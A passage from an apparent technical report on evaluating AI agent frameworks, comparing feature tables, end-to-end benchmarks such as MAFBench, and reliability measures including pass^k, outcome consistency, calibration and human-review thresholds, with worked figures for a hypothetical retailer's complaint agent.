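Their adoption figures show that another common column, the number of stars a project has on GitHub, can be a poor guide to how widely a framework is used. MetaGPT has 59,200 stars but appears in only 2 of the 1,575 projects, while LangGraph has 20,600 stars and appears in 26.

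Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the most-starred quarter of projects combine two or more agent-related frameworks. This is hard to reconcile with their adoption table, where the ten frameworks appear only 199 times in total, so they may have counted other libraries too. But if combining frameworks is at all common, a missing feature does not always make a framework unsuitable. A developer can use LangChain to organise the work and LlamaIndex to search documents. Combining frameworks adds dependencies that can conflict, and Wang and colleagues attribute about 24% of technical obstacles to version problems.

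### Columns based on reported problems

In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) started by collecting the public issues of AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT from January 2023 to March 2026. Filtering left 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests, which five experienced engineers sorted by hand.

The researchers sampled 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few, to compare these bugs with earlier research on deep learning frameworks, the libraries used to build neural networks. In 76% of the sample, the software gave a wrong or missing result or otherwise behaved incorrectly. Crashes made up only 5.5%, compared with 51.4% in deep learning frameworks. The most common causes were wrong configuration (18.9%), misuse of the framework's functions (13.6%), incompatible changes to those functions (12.0%), errors in saving or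 loading structured data (10.6%) and failure to parse the model's output (9.4%). A framework can have any of these problems with a feature and still get a tick for it in a comparison table.

The feature requests support the same conclusion. About 49% were for improvements to an existing function, which a table would already mark as present, compared with 22% for entirely new functions and 19% for connections to outside tools and services.

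The most common motives were more flexible workflows (18.5%), easier development and deployment (16.8%) and support for more models (15.7%). Of STEM Agent's five columns, only memory has its own category among the motives, with 6.8% of requests. The other columns may still be useful, since users rarely request something they haven't thought of. But the requests suggest that a table for the average developer would look quite different.

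Zhu and colleagues caution that their counts are not failure rates. LangChain accounts for 9,019 of the 15,822 issues they began with, but that may be because more people use it and report problems. Their data can help someone decide which columns a comparison table needs, but not what to enter for each framework.

Evaluators can fill in a feature comparison table by running the same small tests on every framework. One column could record whether a framework restores an agent's saved state unchanged, and another whether it reports a missing password at startup instead of failing halfway through a task. Testing takes longer than reading documentation, but the table then records test results instead of developers' claims, and most of these tests don't need a real model.

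### When a table is enough

A tick in a feature table is evidence that a function exists, but it doesn't show that the function works, that it helps, or that the agent uses it on every path. LlamaIndex had a check for duplicate facts that never found any. In MAFBench, a planning feature lowered accuracy. Some systems apply a safeguard to requests that arrive by one route but not another.

A table is often enough to reject a framework that fails a hard requirement. If the courier accepts only A2A 1.0, the retailer can drop any framework listed without it, provided the entry is up to date and no add-on adds support. A framework with a tick stays on the shortlist, but the retailer still has to check the version, run the conformance tests and send the courier a trial request.

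Some requirements can be checked without running tests. A company whose lawyers insist on a particular licence can accept or reject a framework by reading its licence. A team that needs a library it can import into Python can rule out STEM Agent because it is written in TypeScript.

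## The case for end-to-end task benchmarks

An agent may tell the courier about the wrong parcel even if its framework passes its tests and has every feature the retailer needs. To find out whether the assembled agent does what customers want, evaluators have to run it on real complaints with a real model and real tools, then check what happened to the parcels.

A benchmark also lets testers compare frameworks with different designs. LangGraph's graph of steps and CrewAI's crew of roles have few directly comparable parts, but both frameworks can attempt the same task, and a grader that looks only at the result can score them in the same way.

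Benchmark scores can contradict the impression a feature table gives. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao et al., 2025) includes both for seven frameworks. AgentOrchestra and OWL each have five of the table's seven features, such as a planner and several cooperating agents, and SWE-agent has three. But when the frameworks tried to fix 300 real bugs, AgentOrchestra fixed 10, OWL 31 and SWE-agent 159. Yin and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of tools for writing patches (files that describe changes to code), a feature the table doesn't include.

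### How a task benchmark works

*AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs more than 20 benchmarks on many different agents. To do this, the software has to keep the parts of a benchmark separate, which makes it a convenient guide to how a benchmark works. One example of a benchmark task is fixing a bug, as in SWE-bench.

The task specification contains everything particular to this task: the bug report the agent receives, the instruction to write its fix to a file called `patch.txt`, and the list of tests for the grader to run.

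The environment is where the agent works, usually a container, which behaves like a separate computer. It holds a copy of the project with the bug still in it, and every agent starts from the same copy.

A harness adapter connects the agent to the benchmark by translating the task into a form a particular harness accepts, starting the agent and collecting the patch. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-agent, two coding agents, keep their own system prompts and tools, but both receive the same bug report and must produce the same kind of file. Faults in this connection can lower an agent's score. The model Kimi K2.6 sometimes returned its reasoning with an empty message, which the harness OpenClaw did not handle reliably, so the team used a newer version of OpenClaw for that model.

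A stopping rule ends the run when the agent declares that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Yin and colleagues allowed 100 steps. A much lower limit would have failed agents that were close to a solution, and with no limit an agent stuck in a loop could run for days.

For a bug fix, the grader then applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there, so that nothing else the agent changed can affect the result. For other tasks, it may inspect the environment the agent used or compare the agent's answer with a key. Some work has no single right answer, so for one set of office tasks *AgentCompass* has another AI agent compare each result with one from Claude Opus 4.8. Any of these graders can be wrong.

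The completion rate is the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved. SWE-agent fixed 159 of 300 bugs, a rate of 53%. The evaluator also has to decide how to count runs that end for outside reasons, such as an outage at the company that hosts the model. *AgentCompass* can repeat such runs. Repeating them is fair to the model, but it could overstate the reliability of a framework that causes the failures itself, for example by sending too many requests.

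*AgentCompass* also records every action in a run and sorts errors by whether the model, the environment or the framework caused them. This partly answers the objection that a completion rate doesn't show what went wrong. A developer who sees the rate drop can read the failed runs, though that takes longer than reading the name of a failed test.

### MAFBench and the cost of a trivial question

The same model can do much better with one harness than with another. In *AgentCompass*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44% of one set of programming tasks with Mini-SWE-agent and 63% with OpenHands. In *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) built MAFBench to measure how much the framework contributes. They studied nine frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and five aspects of their design: how the framework runs its agents, how it stores memories, how agents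 plan, how they specialise, and which agents can send messages to which. Each experiment varied one aspect and kept the model and the task fixed. They repeated the planning experiment with ten models because planning depends heavily on the model.

One test measured the overhead of running an agent by sending the question "What is 2+2?" through the frameworks 50 times and comparing the response times with those of a direct call to the same model. Responses through the frameworks took between 1.1 and about 62 times as long, though most frameworks added little time. The slowest was Concordia, Google DeepMind's framework for simulating societies, in which agents interact only through a shared world that a "game master" controls. Even for a simple sum, Concordia has to run this world and record what happens in it.

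The delay comes from how Concordia implements this type of design. Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal program with the same design and found that passing everything through a shared world took only milliseconds. An earlier version of their paper put the worst case at 117 times and blamed the type of design, but the later experiment contradicts that explanation.

A test with a mock model could also have measured this overhead, without the variation in a real model's response time, so this result is not the best argument for benchmarks. A trivial question also exaggerates the effect of fixed delays. Two extra seconds triple the length of a one-second call but hardly matter in a ten-minute task.

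### A planning feature that lowers accuracy

The planning experiment is stronger evidence. CrewAI can ask the model to write a plan before it answers, and the plan has to follow a fixed format, or schema. Orogat and colleagues compared this with no plan and with a plan in free text. They used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions that need common sense, and 100 harder problems from a collection called MATH. These are the results on MATH for six of the ten models:

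| Model | No plan | CrewAI plan | Free-text plan | CrewAI plans in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
| Phi-4-14B | 72% | 50% | 69% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 24% | 37% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 60% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 93% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

CrewAI's plan format lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 32 points. If a plan breaks the format, the framework can't parse it, and the agent may fail the question even if the model's reasoning was right. Free-text plans never had this problem. The most capable models always kept to the format and lost almost no accuracy.

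Orogat and colleagues conclude that formatting failures are the main cause of weaker models' losses. But GPT-4.1 lost 26 points without a single formatting failure, so something else about CrewAI's two-stage procedure must have lowered its score, though the experiment doesn't show what.

Neither a test suite nor a feature table could have produced these results. A scripted test can show how CrewAI handles a badly formatted plan, but not that one model writes such plans for half the questions and another for none. A feature table would give CrewAI a tick for planning, which would mislead readers who care about speed, even if they use the most capable models. Claude Opus 5 took 9 to 15 times as long with CrewAI's plans and was no more accurate.

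### Memory, roles and messages

Orogat and colleagues also tested the memory of four frameworks, measuring how well an agent can find facts in long texts, learn during a session, understand whole documents and replace outdated information. With GPT-OSS-20B as the model, overall scores ranged from 6.1 to 23.8 out of 100. LangGraph scored highest with a memory that searches a database for relevant passages. Adding recent conversation to this memory raised its score for finding facts to as much as 44.9, but it then scored almost zero on replacing outdated facts, so such an agent might keep sending parcels to a customer's old address.

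Developers couldn't learn any of this from a count of memory types, but the scores don't clearly rank the frameworks either. LangGraph's overall score varied from 12.8 to 23.8 depending on its settings, and CrewAI's single score of 13.5 falls within that range. If LangGraph scores higher than CrewAI in a comparison, the difference might be due to a setting.

Many frameworks let developers give each agent a role, such as "data scientist". To test whether roles help, Orogat and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to write machine learning programs for five datasets. Giving the model a job title made almost no difference, but giving it an expert's step-by-step procedure helped a great deal on some datasets. For predicting Yelp star ratings, the procedure raised the program's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false ones, from about 42 to between 96 and 100. A perfect score on such a task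 is suspicious, and the program may have had access to the answers. The finding about job titles doesn't depend on that score, though it might not hold for other models.

The last experiment gave groups of 4 to 100 agents puzzles that they could solve only by exchanging messages. In large groups, success ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on which agents could message each other. When all agents had to agree on one value, only groups in which every agent could message every other consistently succeeded, and they needed three rounds of messages at any size. The same structure did badly when agents had to form pairs. With 50 agents, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 80% for a hierarchy.

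Part of that gap may come from the limit on rounds. The limit depended on the longest path between two agents, so the fully connected group had 3 rounds to form pairs and the hierarchy had 13. Still, a scripted test could not have measured the effect of the structure, because the tester would have had to write the messages in advance.

### What MAFBench leaves out

Although MAFBench is meant to evaluate frameworks, only its overhead and memory experiments compare several of them directly. The planning experiment tests only CrewAI, because none of the other frameworks tested has a planning interface. The experiments on roles and messages use MAFBench's own prompts and code, so they don't show which framework to choose, though they can help someone design an agent system.

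Most configurations ran only once. Orogat and colleagues repeated part of the planning experiment five times with four models, and accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points. That variation is small compared with a loss of 32 points, but the repeated runs don't show how much the memory or message results would vary.

Many of the experiments also used small or old models, partly because of cost. The researchers estimate that running the suite costs about $300 with GPT-OSS-20B and ten to a hundred times more with a leading model. They reran one LangGraph memory configuration with Claude Haiku 4.5, and its overall score rose from 23.8 to 30.8. They conclude that a stronger model would not change the ranking of memory designs, but they didn't rerun the other designs, so the ranking could change.

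MAFBench's biggest gap is that it doesn't score tool use, even though agents do most of their useful work through tools. Orogat and colleagues argue that current frameworks leave the choice and use of tools to the model, so tool-use scores would mostly reflect the model. The bug reports in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* suggest otherwise, since the same kind of faulty tool call led to different failures in different harnesses.

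### Seven frameworks on programming tasks

Yin and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks with the same model, DeepSeek-v3.1, and let the agents use each framework's default tools. They asked the agents to write 1,200 small programs from descriptions, look for security flaws in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and fix 300 bugs.

| Framework | Program quality (0 to 1) | Flaws found | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
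|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 0.47 | 59% | 49% | $115 |
| SE-Agent (best of three rounds) | 0.46 | 73% | 54% | $208 |
| GPTSwarm | 0.45 | 78% | 5% | $16 |
| Trae | 0.40 | 62% | 51% | $66 |
| SWE-agent | 0.39 | 76% | 53% | $73 |
| OWL | 0.36 | 57% | 10% | $25 |
| AgentOrchestra | 0.36 | 44% | 3% | $370 |

Program quality is the product of three scores, which measure whether a program is complete, runs and matches the description. Every contract in the second task had a flaw, so the percentages don't show how often a framework would report flaws in sound code.

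A benchmark puts frameworks on one scale, but their order can change completely with the task. GPTSwarm, for example, found the most flaws but fixed hardly any bugs. The order can also change with the settings. SE-Agent revises its work over three rounds, and the third round gave the best result on bug fixing. On program writing, the same process reduced its quality score from 0.46 to 0.15, mainly because far fewer of the programs ran.

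The low bug-fixing scores are for the frameworks without modification. GPTSwarm, OWL and AgentOrchestra lacked patch tools, and GPTSwarm also stops after three cycles by default, while the agents that fixed about half the bugs took between 50 and 80 steps. A developer who added a patch tool and raised the limit might get a very different result. For someone who wants to use a framework without such changes, the scores are a fair warning, and so are the costs. AgentOrchestra spent about $6.40 for each bug it fixed, and Trae spent about 10 cents.

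### Twenty-two frameworks on reasoning problems

In *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) compared 22 frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They built the same two agents in each, one to solve a problem and one to check the answer, and used GPT-5.2 with identical prompts. The problems came from GSM8K, ARC (school science questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (27 kinds of logic and language puzzles).

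Thirteen of the frameworks had average accuracies between 74.6% and 75.9%, although the paper's summary gives the number as twelve. They also cost about the same, mostly 0.14 to 0.18 cents per problem.

Some of the other frameworks failed. Camel kept adding to the text it sent to the model and had not finished BIG-Bench Hard after 11 days. Upsonic repeatedly failed to extract answers from the model's replies and retried, which cost $1,434 in one day. AutoGen's agents exchanged so many messages that they used up the allowance of model calls. Rasheed and colleagues attribute these failures to how the frameworks handle memory, retries and context, not to poor reasoning.

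A developer could write a scripted test for each of these faults, such as one that checks that the prompt stops growing after 50 turns, but only after suspecting the fault. The benchmark exposed these faults without anyone looking for them.

AutoGen answered 91% of the science questions correctly but only 5% of the GSM8K problems. It ran out of calls before finishing, so the 5% may mostly reflect problems it never answered. Mastra did not complete BIG-Bench Hard, and its average counts the missing result as zero. Running out of calls is still a failure for a user, but these scores don't show how well either framework would do with a larger allowance.

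### Where the comparisons agree and conflict

In both comparisons, the frameworks that worked properly had very similar scores. The four that could write patches fixed between 49% and 54% of the bugs, and with 300 bugs, a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The frameworks far below them mostly had an identifiable fault, such as a missing tool or an endless retry. The planning experiment fits this pattern, because CrewAI's format made little difference to accuracy once a model could follow it. These benchmarks are therefore better for identifying frameworks that don't work than for ranking those that do. Cost and speed may be better reasons to choose one working framework over another.

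The studies disagree about GSM8K. In Rasheed and colleagues' comparison, all thirteen leading frameworks solved about 44% of the problems using GPT-5.2. They take this as a sign that the model is weak at multi-step arithmetic and that frameworks don't make up for it. But in MAFBench, even the much older GPT-4o mini solved 86.5% without a plan, and the newer GPT models solved over 94%. GPT-5.2 probably isn't so much worse than these models.

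The more likely cause is something all thirteen frameworks shared, such as the prompt, the limits or the grader. Rasheed and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning but report that outputs were usually very short, often just a label. If the model answered without writing out the steps, that could explain much of the gap. Nearly identical scores across frameworks can result from a problem with the test as well as a limit of the model.

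AutoGen's results also differ, with little delay added to "What is 2+2?" in MAFBench but 9 to 10 seconds per problem in the larger comparison, about twice as long as LangGraph. These findings are compatible because one agent answering a sum does not have to converse with another. Overhead on a trivial question is therefore a poor guide to speed on real work.

None of these studies includes parcels, so the retailer would learn most from a benchmark of its own. It could take 100 past complaints, copy the relevant orders into a test database, and write down what should have happened in each case. Each run might cost far less than the $5 to $15 that Bhardwaj assumes for complex agents, since the four successful frameworks in the bug-fixing task spent between 5 and 36 cents per bug, all rounds included. At 5 to 36 cents per complaint, trying three frameworks on 100 complaints would cost at most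 about $110, plus the time to prepare the cases. Running each complaint only once would not show whether an agent that succeeded would succeed again.

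## The case for measuring reliability separately from success

Suppose the retailer tests two agents on its 100 complaints, running each complaint five times, and both agents handle 80% of the runs correctly. The first agent always resolves the same 80 complaints and fails on the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of success on each run of every complaint. The first agent is much easier to use, because staff can learn which complaints it can't handle and take those themselves, whereas the second might fail on any complaint.

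Two measures distinguish these agents. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, and pass@k is the probability that it succeeds on at least one. Both are averages over tasks. For the erratic agent, pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or nearly 1.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
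| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

A programmer who can generate five patches and keep one that passes the tests should care about pass@5, and might prefer the erratic agent. The retailer can't choose among several attempts at a refund, so it should care about how consistently the agent succeeds.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. An agent with a 57.4% chance of success on every task would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so Kimi-K3 must solve some tasks dependably. Still, the gap between the two models was 9 points on single attempts and 30 points when all 20 attempts had to succeed.

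The model with the higher success rate can be the less reliable one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had each agent attempt a set of programming tasks five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of runs, compared with 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra, and solved more tasks at least once (47 against 36). But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 9.

Repeating runs is affordable for simple tasks. Running each complaint five times would raise the retailer's maximum estimated cost of comparing three frameworks from about $110 to $540.

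### What a completion rate leaves out

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that a completion rate leaves out four properties that engineers routinely check in aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars. These are consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and safety, which here means only that failures do limited harm. They define twelve measures of these properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

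Their main measure of consistency is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

A small number of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row on a given complaint, and that complaint then counts as perfectly consistent. With K runs per task, the expected measured score exceeds the true score C by (1 − C)/K. The erratic agent's true score is 0.36, but its expected measured score is about 0.49 with five runs and 0.39 with 20.

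This formula corrects a mistake in the preprint. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public dashboard, the old formula overestimated the variation between runs. Any task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded on four runs out of five or on three. Consistency scores calculated before the correction, including the range of 30% to 75% that the team first publicised, are therefore too low.

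The formula also uses only success and failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question gets the maximum score for that question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of patient-record audits, addresses this by reporting how often all attempts return the same verdict, right or wrong.

Three other measures of consistency compare the mix of actions in each run, the order of those actions, and the resources used, such as time and money. An agent that spends 10 cents processing one refund and $5 processing an identical one is hard to budget for, even if both refunds are correct.

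Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. In separate tests, Rabanser and colleagues make tools fail, reformat the data that tools return, and reword the user's request. If an agent resolves 80% of complaints normally and 72% when customers make typing errors, its robustness to wording is 0.9.

Predictability depends on the confidence that an agent states after finishing a task. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence in every refund and gets 80% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its success rate, but staff still can't tell which refunds to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The Brier score combines the two:

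P = 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

where cₜ is the stated confidence and yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always reports 80% scores 0.84.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because including it in the average could make an agent that occasionally causes a disaster look acceptable.

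This is a broader use of "reliability" than the classical probability of failure-free operation. By the classical definition, the steady and erratic agents are equally reliable for a customer who arrives with one random complaint, since both fail 20% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that the classical formula can't yet be applied to agents in general because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or what mix of requests to assume. The retailer can better make those choices because it has records of its own complaints.

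### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, and a program checks the final state of the airline's database. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

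Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off random sampling in models that allowed it, but the results still varied. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, adding typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs, the team changed date formats and data field names, or injected faults such as timeouts into calls with a probability of 0.2. The team also used GPT-4o to judge whether the agents had broken any rules.

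The team's main conclusion is that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

On 25 November 2026, Princeton University's dashboard still listed only these 15 models. The newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the dashboard can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 continues the trend. These were its scores on that date, averaged over the two benchmarks:

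| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

An outcome consistency of 0.71, which is typical of this group, is worse than it sounds, because an agent would get that score if its five runs split four to one on 45% of tasks and agreed on the rest. The score also has to be read alongside accuracy, since the least accurate agent scored 0.80 by failing consistently.

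The discrimination scores are the best evidence that evaluations should measure more than success. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its stated confidence was almost no help in identifying which answers were wrong. Its Brier score, where higher is better, was 0.81, below the 0.84 it would have earned by reporting 80% confidence every time.

The test of robustness to tool faults, on which 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or higher, was milder than its fault rate of 0.2 suggests. In the team's published procedure, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with each retry more likely to succeed than the last. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. In a task with ten calls, an agent would have about a one in five chance of seeing any fault.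 A high score therefore shows that agents cope with rare faults, but is little evidence of how they would cope with a courier's server that is down all afternoon.

Agents handled faults better than reworded tasks, particularly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does more harm there because an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different web search, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

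### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency can be as low as 0.36, but the minimum is 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. This partly supports the argument that developers should simply pursue accuracy.

Across the dashboard's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. Some of this correlation follows from the formulas. For example, an agent that always claims to be certain has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. The overall reliability score is therefore less separate from success than the team's argument implies, although individual measures, such as discrimination, can change independently of accuracy. It is also hard to say that reliability "lags", because a ten-point gain in accuracy and a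 0.1 gain in reliability are not the same amount of progress.

Some newer results support the objection. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two models, Luna and the more capable Sol, at diagnosing the causes of software failures, with three attempts per case. Sol's advantage was mostly consistency. It solved only 2 to 7 percentage points more cases at least once, but the share of cases solved on some attempts and not others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol.

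In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found evidence both for and against measuring reliability separately. They applied some of the same reliability measures to five agents that rerun the code of scientific papers. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, though five agents is a small sample. But the agents succeeded on 93% of runs while reporting an average confidence of 32.1%, and no agent's confidence scores distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing. A company that sent every low-confidence result to a person would have paid someone to check mostly correct work.

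Rabanser and colleagues reply that capability makes reliability redundant only when capability is nearly perfect. In *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They admit they could be wrong. Extending their early results in a straight line would have given perfect reliability in three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

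That reply is convincing for a retailer with 1,000 complaints a day, since even a 99% success rate leaves ten customers a day with a wrong answer, and it would help the retailer a great deal to know which ten. Where someone reviews every output, as with most coding assistants, measuring accuracy alone may be enough.

### Choices built into the reliability score

Doing a task the same way every time isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests product names should produce new ones, and a customer doesn't care whether the agent read the refund policy before or after looking up the order. An auditor reconstructing a disputed refund might care. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be useful, and suggest leaving out the measures of action paths where it is.

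This choice matters because outcome consistency, the measure that separates the steady agent from the erratic one, makes up only a third of the consistency score and so a ninth of the overall score. Action paths and resource use each count for as much. In the November 2026 table, the agent with the highest overall reliability ranks third on outcome consistency.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open peer review, objects that equal weights suit few applications and that the total may count correlated properties twice. The reviewer also questions using an AI judge to grade the severity of another AI's failures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by adopting many of the measures without adding them up. It recommends that evaluators set a minimum for each result before testing. A bank can then reject an agent that often breaks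 its rules, however consistent the agent is.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, so their results compare models and don't show which framework makes an agent more reliable. This is the biggest limitation for anyone choosing a framework, because the harness may well affect reliability, as it does completion rates.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rare comparison of how consistently different harnesses succeed with the same model. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a pass^3 of 77.1% with SimpleAgent and 78.8% with OpenHands, while SimpleAgent had the higher pass@3. The harness more likely to solve a task at least once may therefore not be the one more likely to solve it every time, but a 1.7-point difference on 17 tasks is far too small to establish this.

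### Reliability with a human reviewer

Few companies need an agent to work entirely alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI company Scale AI published in September, ask how much human review an agent needs to reach a stated reliability target. Their framework, READY, treats the agent and its reviewers as one system. If the agent's confidence in a result is above a threshold, the system accepts the result. Otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of the whole is

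R = c · a + (1 − c) · h

where c is the share of results accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the reviewers' success rate.

The steady and erratic agents show why this depends on more than accuracy. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time and can check 20 of every 100 complaints. If the steady agent reports low confidence on exactly the 20 complaints it can't handle, the system's reliability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 98%. If the erratic agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the system's reliability with the same amount of review is only 82%.

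Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases from CliniCARE-Bench. In one type of case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record and returns a verdict and its confidence as a percentage.

They chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. This matters because a threshold that works well on the cases used to choose it may do so partly by luck. A system qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability, not just the estimate itself, reached the target.

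With a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy without review, 72.5% and 72.8%. But Claude Sonnet 5 needed reviewers for 29.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 for 39.2%, because Claude Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. About 84% of the verdicts the system accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. A completion rate would have shown the two models as nearly equal, even though GPT-5.4 creates about a third more work for clinicians.

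GLM-5.2's estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the target, but it failed to qualify because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. Its confidence scores took only five different values, so no threshold could separate its good verdicts from its bad ones well enough.

No clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, and these results depend on that assumption. They also calculated that reviewers would have to be right 67.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4. Real reviewers might do worse than 90%, because they would see the cases that the agents were least sure about.

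The target was also modest. Claude Opus 5 reached 75.7% accuracy on the first half of the cases without any review. A hospital would probably want far more than 76%, but no system could exceed 90% under the 90% assumption, and every system needed review of more than nine in ten cases to reach 85%. Much higher targets also require much more evidence. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

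Each system attempted each case only once, so the study can't show whether an agent would return the same verdict on the same patient if run again. A hospital or a retailer could find out by running its test cases several times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, and counting the cases that the system accepted without review on one run and got wrong on another.

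## How much confidence a count of passing tests gives

The figure of about 3,000 trials for a 99.9% success rate comes from a short calculation. The same formula can convert a count of passing tests into a failure rate, but the result is meaningful only under conditions that few test suites meet.

If an agent fails on each request with probability p, independently of the other requests, its chance of handling n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 requests, so 100 successes in a row are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. For 300 requests the chance is just under 5%, so a tester who sees 300 successes in a row can reject a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

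The highest failure rate that n successes can't rule out is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Runs, all successful | Failure rate they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | below 5% |
| 299 | below 1% |
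| 2,995 | below 0.1% |
| 29,956 | below 0.01% |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to claim 99.9% success from 2,995 to about 4,740. An agent also has to be much more reliable than the claimed rate to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 requests still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to recorded conversations with an agent, to estimate how often a new kind of decision will come up. If the last 150 conversations contained none, fewer than 2% of future conversations will contain one, with 95% confidence. Under the paper's conditions, future conversations must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, the tester should fix the number of conversations in advance, and the count starts again when the mix of tasks changes.

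### Applying the formula to 413 tests

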